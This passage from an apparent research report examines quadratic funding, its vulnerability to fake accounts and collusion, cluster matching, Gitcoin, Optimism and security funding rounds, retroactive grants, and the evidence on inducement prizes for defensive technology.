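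The most basic check, a text message to a phone number, is far cheaper to defeat. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that vendors' average price for verifying a fake account by phone over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. The researchers attribute high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. At the American price, $100 pays for 192 accounts and a 26-cent donation from each, and the quadratic formula would assign the attacker's project about $9,600. This is a best case for the attacker, because Gitcoin asks for more than a phone number and some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

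There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI agents have made fake identities cheaper. The Cambridge team says that generative AI makes bots more persuasive and harder to spot, but its price index doesn't isolate any effect of AI on cost. human.tech, which has an obvious stake in the problem, reports Anthropic's finding that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fake accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. That shows how many accounts well-funded organisations can run, but not how AI affected the price.

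The stronger concern is that AI makes fakes harder to detect. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a project with 207 supporting wallets that were all created around the same time, gave similar amounts and supported no other project. An AI agent could easily vary all of these details. Detection has also become more sophisticated. human.tech's *Human Passport x Gitcoin Grants* (2025) says the company now protects Gitcoin's rounds with its own machine-learning models. Because the models are proprietary, fraudsters can't easily study them, but outsiders also can't check how many honest donors they exclude.

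Rounds that let AI agents donate would have a further problem. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that biometrics and social connections can't establish that an agent is unique. Among other measures, it suggests requiring collateral for each agent. But Bennett's team shows that collateral, like any charge per account, would only slow a rich attacker down, and a refundable deposit does even less because the attacker gets it back.

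### Keeping donations secret from bribers

Identity checks don't stop a project from bribing real people, but secret ballots might. PSE's *Welcome to MACI* explains that blockchain transactions are public by default, so voters can easily prove to a briber how they voted and collect their reward. MACI software hides individual votes but publishes the result. Buterin proposed the idea in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, and MACI can be used with quadratic rules.

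It works in four steps:

1. Each voter registers a public key, which identifies their messages.
2. Voters send encrypted votes that only a coordinator can read.
3. A voter can switch to a new key in an encrypted message, after which votes signed with the old key don't count.
4. The coordinator counts the valid votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the count is correct without revealing who voted for what.

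The third step defeats the briber. A voter can secretly switch keys and then sign whatever the briber wants with the old key. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) explains that only the voter and the coordinator know whether that vote is valid. The briber therefore can't tell whether the bribe worked.

According to the specification by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, MACI protects against collusion only if the coordinator is honest, though even a dishonest one can't censor votes or falsify the result. MACI also relies on a separate identity system to give each legitimate voter one key, so it offers no protection against Sybil attacks.

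Even published totals can reveal how someone voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who has a voting weight of 1.2 when everyone else has a weight of 1. Alice chose the option whose total ends in .2. Donors to a quadratic round can give any amount, so a briber might be able to ask a donor to give an unusual amount and then look for its trace in the total.

A briber also doesn't need to check individual donations if the payment depends on the outcome. For example, a project could promise all its followers a token if it finishes in the top three. Employees who want to please their boss will donate as instructed whether or not anyone can check. Secrecy would also have prevented members of the public from spotting the 207 look-alike wallets.

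### Limiting each pair of donors

A different approach is to accept that some donors will coordinate and match their donations less generously. The ordinary quadratic match is a sum over pairs of donors, in which donors i and j add 2√(cᵢcⱼ). *Pairwise coordination subsidies* multiplies each pair's contribution by

M/(M + T),

where M is an amount that the organisers choose and T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects in the round. The more two people give to the same projects, the larger T is and the smaller their match. However much they give, a pair can never extract more than 2M.

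This works very well against the two rich colluders. With M set at $10, their donations of $10,800 each earn about $20 in matching funds before scaling, instead of $21,600. But the 217 fake accounts still earn about $20,600, compared with $21,600 under the ordinary formula, because each pair gives too little to trigger much of a discount. A group of k colluders can earn at most k(k − 1)M, or nearly $470,000 for 217 accounts. Buterin suggests a smaller M for accounts that have passed fewer identity checks. That would help, but the protection would again depend on those checks.

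The rule also penalises honest people with similar interests. One commenter on Buterin's proposal raised the case of people who support every climate project. Buterin conceded that the scheme discriminates against genuinely strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways to cooperate. This argument is persuasive for a company and its employees, but less so for strangers who all care about the climate and have no other way to fund projects together. Jiajia and colleagues add that organic communities often overlap a lot, and that the rule may penalise donors who use a ready-made list of recommended projects.

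Colluders can avoid the discount by never donating to the same project. Two fraudsters could each set up a fake project and persuade innocent people to support it. Buterin agreed that this was a risk and doubted that any mechanism could distinguish a project that benefits many people from one that has tricked them into thinking so. He suggested refunding part of a donation years later if people still thought the project had been a good idea. Jiajia and colleagues describe another trick, which is to split one project into several small ones and send different donors to each.

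One proposed way to detect collusion is to measure how successfully a group of donors has maximized its match, instead of looking for particular tricks. The "optimality gap" compares the match the group received with the most it could have received by rearranging the same donations. Colluders want the largest match possible, so their gap should be small, and human reviewers can examine groups with small gaps. Some of these may be honest, very efficient campaigns, but a review would harm them much less than an automatic penalty.

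### Rewarding agreement between groups

Cluster matching, also called connection-oriented quadratic funding, rewards support from different groups more than support from one group. Miller and colleagues designed it, and they begin their argument for it with friendships among contributors rather than fraud.

Their theorem shows that donors who care about one another, even slightly, push funding too high. In the example of the 100 people and the $5,000 security project, funding rises to $9,950 if each person values every other person's benefit 1% as much as their own.

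When the pool is fixed, the excess comes from other projects. Miller and colleagues imagine one project that benefits two people and another that benefits only one, who has many friends. The friends donate out of sympathy, and as their number grows, the second project takes nearly the whole pool, even though no one has cheated. A Sybil account is an extreme case of such a friend, since its donations serve only its creator's interests.

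Cluster matching needs a list of groups and their members. For each pair of groups, it adds up a project's donations from people in the first group but not the second, and does the same for people in the second but not the first. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The match is the sum of these square roots over all pairs, counting each pair twice. If every donor is a separate group, this is ordinary quadratic funding.

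Suppose two projects each have eight donors who give $1. Under the ordinary formula, each project gets a match of $56. The first project's donors all work for the same company and belong to no other group. The group-based formula needs donors from two different groups to form a pair, so this project's match is zero. The second project has four donors from the company and four from a university, with nobody in both. Each group gives $4 in total, the square root of the product of the two totals is $4, and counting the pair in both orders gives a match of $8. Scaling to fit the pool would then raise or lower the $8, but the first project's match would stay at zero.

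Choosing the groups is the hard part. Gitcoin looked for public records of its donors' events and memberships, but found them for only about 20% of donors. It then tried grouping people who had supported exactly the same list of projects. In a round with ten projects, 512 different lists include any given project, so a fraudster could make 512 fake accounts look like 512 separate communities by adding small gifts to different combinations of the other projects.

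The version that Gitcoin adopted treats each project as a group. A donor belongs to the group of every project they support, with a weight equal to the share of their money that goes to it. Someone who supports only one project belongs only to that project's group. All the project's other donors belong to it too, so there is no one outside the group to pair them with, and their donation adds nothing to the match. If the 207 look-alike wallets had each given $1, they would have earned $42,642 before scaling under the ordinary formula. Under cluster matching they would earn nothing, and neither would an honest newcomer who supports a single tool.

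A careful fraudster can still adapt. Suppose 24 fake accounts each give $2 to the worthless scanner and $2 to one of 12 other projects, with two accounts for each project. The scanner's match is $264 before scaling, compared with $1,104 under the ordinary formula. The fraudster loses the $48 given to other people's projects, so the attack is profitable only if the pool covers more than about 18% of the full match. Cluster matching makes fraud more expensive but doesn't strictly limit what a group can take. An earlier design guaranteed that a group's match would grow no faster than the square root of what its members gave, but Miller and colleagues dropped it because in practice it gave almost every project the same amount.

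### How well does cluster matching work?

Most of the evidence in favour comes from the people who designed it. One of the three authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during the design and parts of the research, and another, Glen Weyl, co-invented quadratic funding. They disclose the Gitcoin job, and they chose to interview round managers who did not work for Gitcoin and whom they had not spoken to before.

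All eight managers, including the six who had complained of a popularity contest, thought cluster matching distributed the money better, and five said it gave a clearer signal of what would benefit the community. One manager said it helped against fraud and gave grantees a simple message not to try to game the system. Another objected that donors who independently agreed on which projects were good were "getting penalized". This is a serious flaw for a funder who wants informed donors, because people who study the projects carefully should agree more often than people who don't.

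Gitcoin's organisers could choose which rule to use. Of 38 rounds since late 2023, 32 (84%) used cluster matching or a blend of it with the ordinary formula. The paper's abstract gives an adoption rate of 89%, which fits the share of the money, about $4 million out of $4.5 million. Organisers liked the new rule, but we can't tell from their choices whether the money went to better projects. *Leveling the Field* claims an improvement of about 50% in funding allocations but doesn't explain what improved.

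Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups of five, who varied in how much they valued a single project and how much they cared about one another. Over 50 trials for each setting, cluster matching came closer to the best possible outcome than ordinary quadratic funding across the whole range of sympathy they tested. This held even when people's sympathies had little to do with their groups, which is encouraging because real data on groups will always be rough.

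But the simulated donors had only one project to support and a sponsor with unlimited money, while Gitcoin's projects compete for a small pool. Nobody in the simulation was trying to cheat. The groups were also fixed in advance, whereas a Gitcoin donor can change groups by donating to something else. The results support the theory about sympathy but provide little evidence about fraud.

Four of the eight managers worried that cluster matching would reduce participation. One manager said that under the ordinary formula, a dollar might bring a project $100 in match, which excited donors and gave projects a reason to recruit them. Under cluster matching, a new donor may add nothing to the match. Two others expected it to increase participation, because it gives donors a reason to support several projects and projects a reason to look beyond their own supporters. Miller and colleagues did not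 measure which effect was larger.

Gitcoin advises against cluster matching for tight-knit groups and says it may disadvantage new projects. Both warnings apply to a funding round for a small research field such as AI safety, where many of the people best able to judge a project already work together.

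## Have quadratic and retroactive rounds paid for genuine public goods?

By 2025, Gitcoin had sent more than $60 million to open-source projects, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum focused Open-Source Funding Platform Gitcoin to Close Primary Software Dev Unit* (2025). Most of the evidence on quadratic funding in practice comes from Gitcoin and a few other organisations built around Ethereum. It is fairly easy to show that many recipients produce public goods, because they give away software that anyone can use, but much harder to show that they would have produced less without the money.

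### Where Gitcoin's money went

Gitcoin's first round, in 2019, paid out $38,000. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, provided $25,000 of this and about 200 donors gave the rest. The fifteenth round, in 2022, distributed $4.4 million. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history that Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki drafted with the AI model Claude, describes how the funders and causes changed:

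| Period | Who paid | What the rounds supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ethereum Foundation | Open-source Ethereum software |
| 2020–21 | Cryptocurrency companies and wealthy individuals | Ethereum and neighbouring projects |
| 2022 | Sponsors of separate rounds | Also climate, longevity and advocacy |
| 2023–24 | Gitcoin's accumulated matching pool | Open-source software and Ethereum infrastructure |
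| 2025 | Gitcoin and outside partners | Chosen fields, such as developer tools and privacy |

The 2022 cause rounds took Gitcoin furthest from cryptocurrency. Sponsors had committed over $900,000 to four of them before the fifteenth round opened, but Gitcoin soon narrowed its focus again.

These categories don't show how much went to defensive work. The clearest figure comes from Gitcoin's twenty-fourth round (GG24), in October 2025. Goverland, which tracks votes in blockchain organisations, records that privacy projects were due $100,000 of Gitcoin's $1,175,000 in matching money, or 8.5%. Some of the $425,000 for developer tools probably paid for security work too. In *GG24 Privacy Round Retrospective*, Guilding (2025) reports that 93 privacy projects raised about 35 ether (Ethereum's currency), an average of less than 0.4 each, and considers the matching money too small for the field's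 importance.

### What donors chose in 2019

In his *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin examined an early round in which 477 people gave $163,279 to 80 projects and sponsors added $100,000. He compared the results with what the Ethereum Foundation tended to fund, and concluded that donors were right to support education and community projects, which the foundation had undervalued. He was less sure about their support for Burner Wallet, a payment tool that was very easy to use but less secure than its rivals. He had never taken it seriously, but he welcomed a corrective to technical insiders like himself. He was disappointed that Gitcoin's own maintenance fund got a match of only $202.

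These are one well-informed person's opinions, and Buterin acknowledges that any such review reflects the reviewer's tastes. The review does show that donors found projects an expert had overlooked.

It also includes a bad result for security. One project fuzzed two widely used Ethereum programs, which means it fed them unusual inputs to find bugs. The project received a $415 match, when the ordinary quadratic formula would have given it about $2,000. Two donors had given $4,500 each, so Buterin's limit on the match for each pair of donors applied. Two such donors might be colluding, but they might also be the only people who understood why the work mattered, which is common in security.

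Popular projects received more matching funds per dollar donated, as well as more in total. Prysm and Nimbus were both building software for the next version of Ethereum, but Prysm was matched at $2.23 per dollar and Nimbus at 44 cents. Buterin found it hard to argue that Prysm was more of a public good than Nimbus, and blamed part of the gap on "inequality of attention". He suggested trying an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2 in the funding formula, which would narrow such gaps but give up the efficiency result. Round managers later also complained that the rounds were popularity contests.

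### A round for Ethereum's security

The largest test of quadratic funding for defensive work took place in April and May 2026. TheDAO Security Fund contributed 500 ether for projects that protect Ethereum's users, and Giveth, a donation platform, ran the round. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 donors gave over $315,000 to 134 projects. With other sponsors' contributions, the final pool was 637 ether, worth very roughly $1.3 million based on what those sponsors paid in dollars. EtherWorld is a media partner of Giveth, so its praise for the round is somewhat less reliable, but its figures are detailed.

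The largest match, 31.2 ether, went to SEAL 911, which responds to hacking emergencies. The Red Guild, which does security education and research, received 27.8. ZachXBT, an independent investigator, received 25.4. Revoke.cash, which helps people manage the permissions they have given to apps, received 22.1. These all look like public goods, at least for people who use cryptocurrency. A warning about a thief, for example, protects people who never donated.

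The cap of 5% of the pool applied to each project, not each organisation, and four of the ten best-funded projects carried the SEAL name. EtherWorld reads this as a sign of trust in SEAL while warning against letting one group dominate future rounds. Nothing suggests that SEAL did anything wrong, but a less scrupulous group could split its work into several projects to get round the cap.

The organisers tried to solve the problem that had hurt the fuzzing project by giving experts more influence. They gave badges to 200 security professionals and a fourfold multiplier to badge holders in the matching calculation. The 172 badge holders who donated were only 4% of donors, so the extra weight may have helped projects that few other people could assess.

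Some of the money the experts donated was not their own, though. The audit company CertiK gave badge holders $50,000 to donate, according to Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security*. People give away someone else's money more freely, so these donations are weaker evidence of what the projects were worth to the donors. CertiK's money may also explain part of the cluster of donors who gave $100 to $500, which EtherWorld interprets as a sign of conviction, since $50,000 split among 200 badge holders is $250 each.

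More such rounds are planned. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) describes an endowment of over 75,000 ether, left unclaimed after a 2016 hack, which should earn about $8 million a year at early-2026 prices. The fund plans to distribute these earnings through quadratic rounds, retroactive grants and ranked-choice votes. Octant's *epoch 13 the privacy round* (2026) announced a 100-ether quadratic round for October 2026, open to Ethereum projects and to tools for the wider internet, such as secure messaging.

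### How much did the formula decide?

People made many of the most important decisions before the formula was applied. More than 250 projects applied to the security round, and Giveth's *Join the round* (2026) explains that a curation team checked the applicants. Rejected projects got no match. For accepted projects, the formula only determined the size of the match, between the organisers' minimum of a third of an ether and a maximum of 31.87.

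In GG24, Gitcoin's governance process also set each field's budget. Before the round, an amendment moved $100,000 from interoperability (how different systems work together) to privacy. Donors then influenced how matching money was divided within some fields, but the 8.5% for privacy reflects the views of Gitcoin's voters.

A technical rule can move a lot of money. In its twelfth round, Gitcoin capped each project at 2.5% of a $1 million pool. Owocki's history estimates that ten of the 758 projects hit the cap and that this freed $414,000 for the others. Without the cap, those ten would have taken about two-thirds of the pool.

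The cluster matching formula may have done more than identity checks to limit the influence of fake donors. In GG24's round for developer tools, Giveth looked for fake donors who had passed the identity checks and found that excluding them made no practical difference to the results under cluster matching. However, the identity checks may have already stopped most of the fraud.

None of these rounds therefore shows that donors can pick out defensive technology without help. *The d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) says that nobody has vetted which projects live up to their defensive claims. It proposes asking whether a product works, whether it would still serve defence if it succeeded, and how it would fund itself. Its example for the second question is a deepfake detector that someone repurposes to make better deepfakes. A funder would have to investigate this before the round.

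### Gitcoin ends its general rounds

In April 2025, Gitcoin announced that it was closing its software unit, largely because the unit was unprofitable (The Block, *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division*, 2025). Gitcoin said demand had never been higher. The closure is therefore better evidence about the business of selling grant software than about quadratic funding.

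GG24 went ahead that October, with each field expected to raise outside money. At launch, partners had pledged $632,500 and Gitcoin $1,175,000, so outside money made up 35% of the total, well short of the 60% to 70% target. Gitcoin's strategy for 2026 gives the outside share as 54%, which matches the partners' pledges as a percentage of Gitcoin's contribution, not of the total.

Early in 2026, Mathilda DV.eth proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* to replace Gitcoin Grants in its existing form with a year of smaller campaigns for defensive technology. The campaigns would have curated entry, payment by milestone and compulsory reports on outcomes. Ordinary grant-makers use these tools, and it is telling that an organisation with Gitcoin's experience wanted them. One commenter estimated that the campaigns would have about $150,000 in matching money. Gitcoin spent $159,891 on operations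 in the first quarter alone, according to its budget report, *Gitcoin DAO* (MathildaDV, 2026).

The same report confirmed the switch to defensive technology but also announced a new focus on people whose livelihoods AI threatens. By July, Gitcoin (2026) was planning a local platform to help professionals who lose their jobs to AI find work and mutual aid. It still described quadratic funding as "battle-tested" and kept a matching pool of about $10.2 million for public goods. The description is fair if it means the software can move money at scale, but that is little evidence of what the money achieved.

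### Paying for work that is already done

Retroactive funding pays for completed work according to how beneficial it is judged to have been. The best-known programme is run by Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. Optimism has distributed over 71 million of its own tokens in four rounds. The programme's rationale is that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

In Optimism's retroactive funding rounds, teams submit evidence of their contributions, and selected community members called badgeholders vote on how to divide the money. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Optimism turned votes into payments using quadratic voting in the first round, the mean vote in the second, and versions of the median in the third and fourth.

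Suppose five badgeholders have 100 votes each and must divide $1 million between a patching tool and a popular app. Two are security specialists, who give the tool 64 votes and the app 36. The other three give all their votes to the app and leave the tool blank. Quadratic voting adds up the square roots of the votes, while the other two rules take the mean or median of the votes cast, ignoring blanks. Each project is paid in proportion to its score. Now suppose the app's three supporters each move a single vote to the tool:

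| Rule | Tool's payment at first | After three single votes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $276,000 | $312,000 |
| Mean of votes cast | $462,000 | $262,000 |
| Median of votes cast | $390,000 | $10,000 |

Under both the mean and the median, the extra votes hurt the tool by lowering its typical score, which Yu and colleagues call a phantom vote attack. Counting blanks as zeros prevents the attack under the mean, but under the median the tool would get nothing because most voters left it blank. Optimism added a minimum number of votes in the third round and upper and lower limits in the fourth, though Yu and colleagues think attacks remained plausible.

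In quadratic voting, voters can gain power by agreeing to support each other's favourite projects. If a voter gives 100 votes to one project, its score rises by 10. If two voters with different favourites each split their votes evenly between both, each project gains √50 + √50, or about 14.1, which raises each voter's power by 41%. Similarly, 16 colluders with 16 favourites could quadruple their power. This is serious but much milder than collusion in quadratic funding, because quadratic voting doesn't square the sum of the square roots.

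A colluder gains by cheating partners unless they expect to meet again, as is also true of project owners who fund each other. Yu's team therefore recommends changing the voters between rounds. A programme that did this would lose some of its experienced voters, which matters most in specialised fields.

The team also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and found quadratic voting by far the hardest to manipulate. When projects colluded, its distortion score was about 0.25, compared with over 9,000 for the mean and median. Although the phantom vote problem is real, this gap exaggerates quadratic voting's advantage because the paper's formulas model different attacks for different rules. The attack on quadratic voting leaves honest votes intact, while the attacks on the other two rules cut every vote outside the scheme to almost nothing.

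Honest badgeholders also struggle to judge projects. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a 2025 research agenda by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues who work in the field, reports that the 24 badgeholders in Optimism's first round could not distinguish large benefits from small ones. By the third round, badgeholders had too much to read. The fourth relied more on metrics, which saved effort but biased the selection of projects. Median voting also flattened the rewards. The top 1% of projects received only six times as much as the median project, which is far too small a difference if a few projects produce most of the benefit.

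Holders of the cryptocurrency Zcash run a similar programme for completed work that anyone can verify. In September 2026 they began voting on 37 proposals (*Q3 Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Voting Now Open!*, 2026).

### Expert review against automatic rewards

Metrics could relieve overloaded judges, but they are easy to fake. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of paying for open-source software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which had €17 million in 2024, relies on experts, while the tea project uses an automatic score.

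Applicants to the Sovereign Tech Fund explain why their software matters, what work it needs and what that would cost. Staff technologists and outside experts review the application, which can take up to six months, and the fund pays as the project reaches agreed milestones. A fraudster would have to fake a consistent history of use, probably over years. Someone impersonating a real project might fool the reviewers but couldn't deliver the work, because they wouldn't have permission to change the project's code.

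tea plans to reward developers with its own digital token. It scores software packages mainly by how many other packages depend on them, so a fraudster can raise a package's score by publishing thousands of empty packages that list it as a dependency. Swierzy's team found 71,710 such fakes on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, or about 2% of everything listed there. They checked a random sample of 100 and found no mistakes. The attack began while tea was still running a test version and its token had no monetary value.

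The fake packages also harmed outsiders by taking up 532 places on the list of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, which security researchers have used as a sample of trustworthy software. None appeared in the top 1,000 when the team also counted indirect dependents, so a better metric would have resisted this particular attack. But the team doubts that any of the metrics it examined could safely control payments automatically.

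The researchers compare tea and the Sovereign Tech Fund on uneven evidence. They observed a real attack on tea but judged the Fund by reasoning about its procedures, some of which are secret. They also describe tea as unique, so its failure doesn't show that every decentralised scheme would fail. Gitcoin and Optimism involve people in the step from metric to payment, and the attack on tea shows why they need to.

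### Did the money change what people built?

Most recipients' work benefits people who didn't pay for it, although in many cases those people are other Ethereum users. One exception is a GG24 round that, according to *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* (2026), paid for tools that help communities fund public goods rather than for public goods themselves.

A round can fund genuine public goods without adding much to what would have happened anyway. The fuzzing project already had $9,000 from two donors, so its $415 match probably changed very little. In the security round, the trading firm Wintermute added $200,000 after donations had closed. That money can help recipients do more in future, but it can't have attracted any donors or projects to the round.

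Owocki unintentionally gave a reason to doubt that the rounds paid for genuine public goods. In a late-2025 update to Gitcoin's community, he estimated that investing in the standout projects from past rounds, instead of giving them grants, could have returned 100 to 300 times the money. If so, some recipients were excellent commercial prospects that private investors might have funded anyway. But a small early grant may instead have kept a team going until investors noticed it. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing recipients with similar projects that got no grant. The security round's organisers could attempt this by following the applicants they only narrowly accepted or rejected.

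Retroactive funding makes additionality even harder to establish, because the payment can't change work already finished. The payment helps only if developers expected it when they began or if it lets them continue. Badgeholders who vote according to benefit will allocate as much to a tool that a company would have built anyway as to an equally beneficial one that depended on the reward.

Research on open-source funding in general is more positive. Swierzy and colleagues reviewed 21 papers and concluded that funding improves projects' maintenance and chances of survival. One of the papers found that several funding sources raised projects' scores for security practices. But donations rarely provide a living income, and maintainers often save them. Small, irregular matches may therefore achieve less than a contract for specific work.

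In 2019, Burner Wallet's developer received $23,911 in the third round, which Buterin thought would come surprisingly close to a normal salary if the grants recurred regularly. In their research agenda, dwddao and colleagues list the timing of payments, which they call the deployment problem, as one of three problems still unsolved after more than $150 million of public goods funding around Ethereum. Two-week rounds wear out donors and projects, leave money idle between rounds and make it hard for developers to plan. Some programmes now pay continuously. Protocol Guild, for example, has channelled over $30 million to more than 190 contributors in payments spread over time.

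The agenda's second problem is allocation, which means deciding whose preferences should count and how to combine them. Ordinary donors may know too little, while relying on experts concentrates power in people who lack a democratic mandate. The third problem is measuring impact and using the results to improve later decisions. Even in retrospect, evaluators struggle to tell how much good followed a project and whether the project caused it. One suggestion in the agenda is that early funders could stake money on their choices and profit if later evaluations find a large benefit. But this would reward good judgement only if the evaluations were sound.

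The programmes had agreed on little beforehand, as became clear when one reader asked what outcomes the $150 million was meant to achieve. In the same discussion, a participant suggested tracking simpler measures until someone works out how to measure impact, such as how long money sits idle and how many developers leave when their funding ends. Those figures would help organisers run better rounds, but they would not show whether a team had been funded for years to build something nobody uses.

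## When do prizes bring forth technology that grants would not?

Unlike most retroactive funders, the sponsor of an inducement prize announces the reward and conditions before developers start. But because entrants bear the risk of failure, they do only as much work as they are willing and able to pay for.

### Five teams and $10 million

Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million for a tool that patches software automatically, and five equally capable teams consider entering. If one of them is sure to win, each has a one-in-five chance, so a team that enters would win $2 million on average. A risk-neutral team, which cares only about the average, would spend at most that much.

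Most teams would spend much less than that. A cautious team with $5 million, which sees an even chance of doubling or halving its money as no better than keeping it, would spend at most about $1.1 million. A team with $400,000 and no backers can spend only $400,000, however good its idea is. Investors can help, but one who wants to double their money on average would pay no more than $1 million for a claim to the whole prize.

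| Five identical teams | Most each would spend | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, one sure to win | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Risk-neutral, even chance that nobody wins | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Cautious, with $5 million each | about $1.1 million | about $5.6 million |
| No backers, with $400,000 each | $0.4 million | $2.0 million |

The value of this spending depends on how much the teams' ideas differ. If all five use the same method, a $2 million grant to one team would have bought the same tool. If they try unrelated methods that each have a 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one team succeeds. A grant-maker could get the same odds by funding all five, but would have to know which five to fund.

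A prize therefore has an advantage when the sponsor can describe success but can't tell who will achieve it. Success is easier to describe for a patching tool than for AI alignment research, where sponsors have also tried prizes. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a study of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform. People whose field was far from the problem were more likely to solve it, and a grant panel would probably turn such people down.

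Prizes are a poor choice for routine work, where a contract with one competent firm avoids duplicated effort. They also require the sponsor to guess what the invention is worth. Williams (2012), in *Innovation inducement prizes*, explains that patents may work better when inventors know much more than the sponsor about costs and benefits, because firms then drop projects that customers wouldn't pay for. Patents have less of this advantage for defensive technology, because customers pay too little for it.

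### First to finish or best on the day

A first-past-the-post prize goes to the first team that reaches a fixed target. It rewards speed, but a team that thinks a rival is about to win has good reason to give up. The alternative is a contest with a deadline, in which the best entry on the day wins. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatic software repair, worked this way. A deadline suits problems where nobody knows how good a solution could be. However, judging is harder, and the sponsor may have to pay for a poor winning entry unless the rules set a minimum standard.

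Kudymowa and colleagues also review studies of how many people should compete and how to divide the money. In 10,000 software contests, limiting entry made each entrant try harder but reduced the chance of an exceptional solution. When the problem was very uncertain, more entrants improved the overall result. In an experiment with 184 participants, giving the whole prize to one winner produced more novel work than splitting it. But other research found that people who lost a winner-takes-all contest put less effort into the next one. A sponsor who plans several rounds in a small field should probably pay the runners-up.

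### Should the winner keep the patent?

Most large modern prizes let winners keep their intellectual property, which can leave the problem of access unsolved. A winner with exclusive rights to a patching tool could set a price that shuts out half the hospitals, like the seller in the earlier example. Open release would let every hospital use the tool, but the winner would then have little reason to make it easy to install or keep it up to date.

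Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a literature review by a British organisation that runs prizes, covers two theoretical answers. Galasso, Mitchell and Virag argue for combining cash with a patent. The cash rewards qualities that can be measured, and the patent gives the winner a reason to improve qualities that the rules can't specify. Shavell and van Ypersele would instead let inventors choose between the cash and the patent. Those whose invention is a commercial success would keep the patent, while those whose invention is worth more to society than to customers would take the cash and let others use the invention freely.

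Inventors did sort themselves in roughly this way in Britain between 1750 and 1850. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. It finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and bypassed the prizes. This is disappointing for ordinary innovation policy, but a funder of defensive technology might welcome it, because inventions that sell well need the least help.

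A sponsor who intends to buy the finished product can also reward the inventor with the contract to supply it. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, model a sponsor who can't verify the inventor's research effort and doesn't know each supplier's cost of carrying out the idea. In their model, the best reward is mainly the supply contract. The sponsor favours the inventor over rival suppliers when the innovation's value is above a certain threshold and handicaps the inventor when it is below. The sponsor adds a cash prize only if the innovation is valuable enough.

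Rewarding an inventor with a contract can be cheaper than paying a cash prize. As a simplified example, suppose a health ministry must pay $400,000 to have a new tool installed, whichever firm does the work, because it can't see the firms' true costs. If the inventor can do it for $300,000, the inventor makes a $100,000 profit at no extra cost to the ministry. A $100,000 prize would come on top of the $400,000. But if a rival could have done the work for $250,000, favouring the inventor wastes $50,000 of society's resources. A charity that wants free software has no installation contract to give, but it could offer one for maintenance.

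### A century of ploughs and reapers

The best causal evidence on inducement prizes comes from farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and produced 1,986 awards. The Society usually published its list of prizes a year before each show. Its engineers then tested the machines, for instance by running reapers on a working farm at harvest time. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved version of one of those entries.

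Brunt and colleagues matched the prizes to British patents to test whether a type of machine attracted more patents in years when it had more prizes. From 1856 to 1872, the Society followed a three-year rotation that it had fixed in 1855. Machines for tillage and drainage came first, then those for growing and harvesting crops, and then those for preparing crops and animal feed. If the Society had chosen topics each year, it might have picked fashionable ones, where patents would have risen anyway. Waves of invention are unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance.

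In those years, one extra medal was associated with 8% more patents and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. The researchers separately counted patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention was valuable. An extra medal was associated with 18% more of these patents and a gold medal with 23% more, but both results became statistically uncertain after accounting for prize money. Over the whole century, neither medals nor money had a detectable effect on patents.

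The positive findings therefore depend on 17 years of data, and the Society offered only 16 gold medals in the whole century. Brunt's team acknowledges that inventors may also have delayed their patents to coincide with the right show, or patented ideas they would otherwise have kept secret. The team found no clear sign that inventors had switched from other types of machine to chase prizes, and its 2011 working paper concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase. But the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), attributes part of the increase to redirected effort.

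This study doesn't show that large cash prizes fail, because the cash on offer was small, on average about a third of the price of a single winning machine. Medals were also worth money, since manufacturers could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. Kudymowa and colleagues recommend prestige over very large cash rewards, partly because of this study. This advice is sensible for products with paying customers, but a medal is worth much less to someone who gives a security tool away.

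### Why there is so little evidence

Williams judged in 2012 that there was "a very small evidence base" for policy. Ten years later, Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself, the one on farm machinery. They trust that the effect was positive but doubt that much can be learned about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery.

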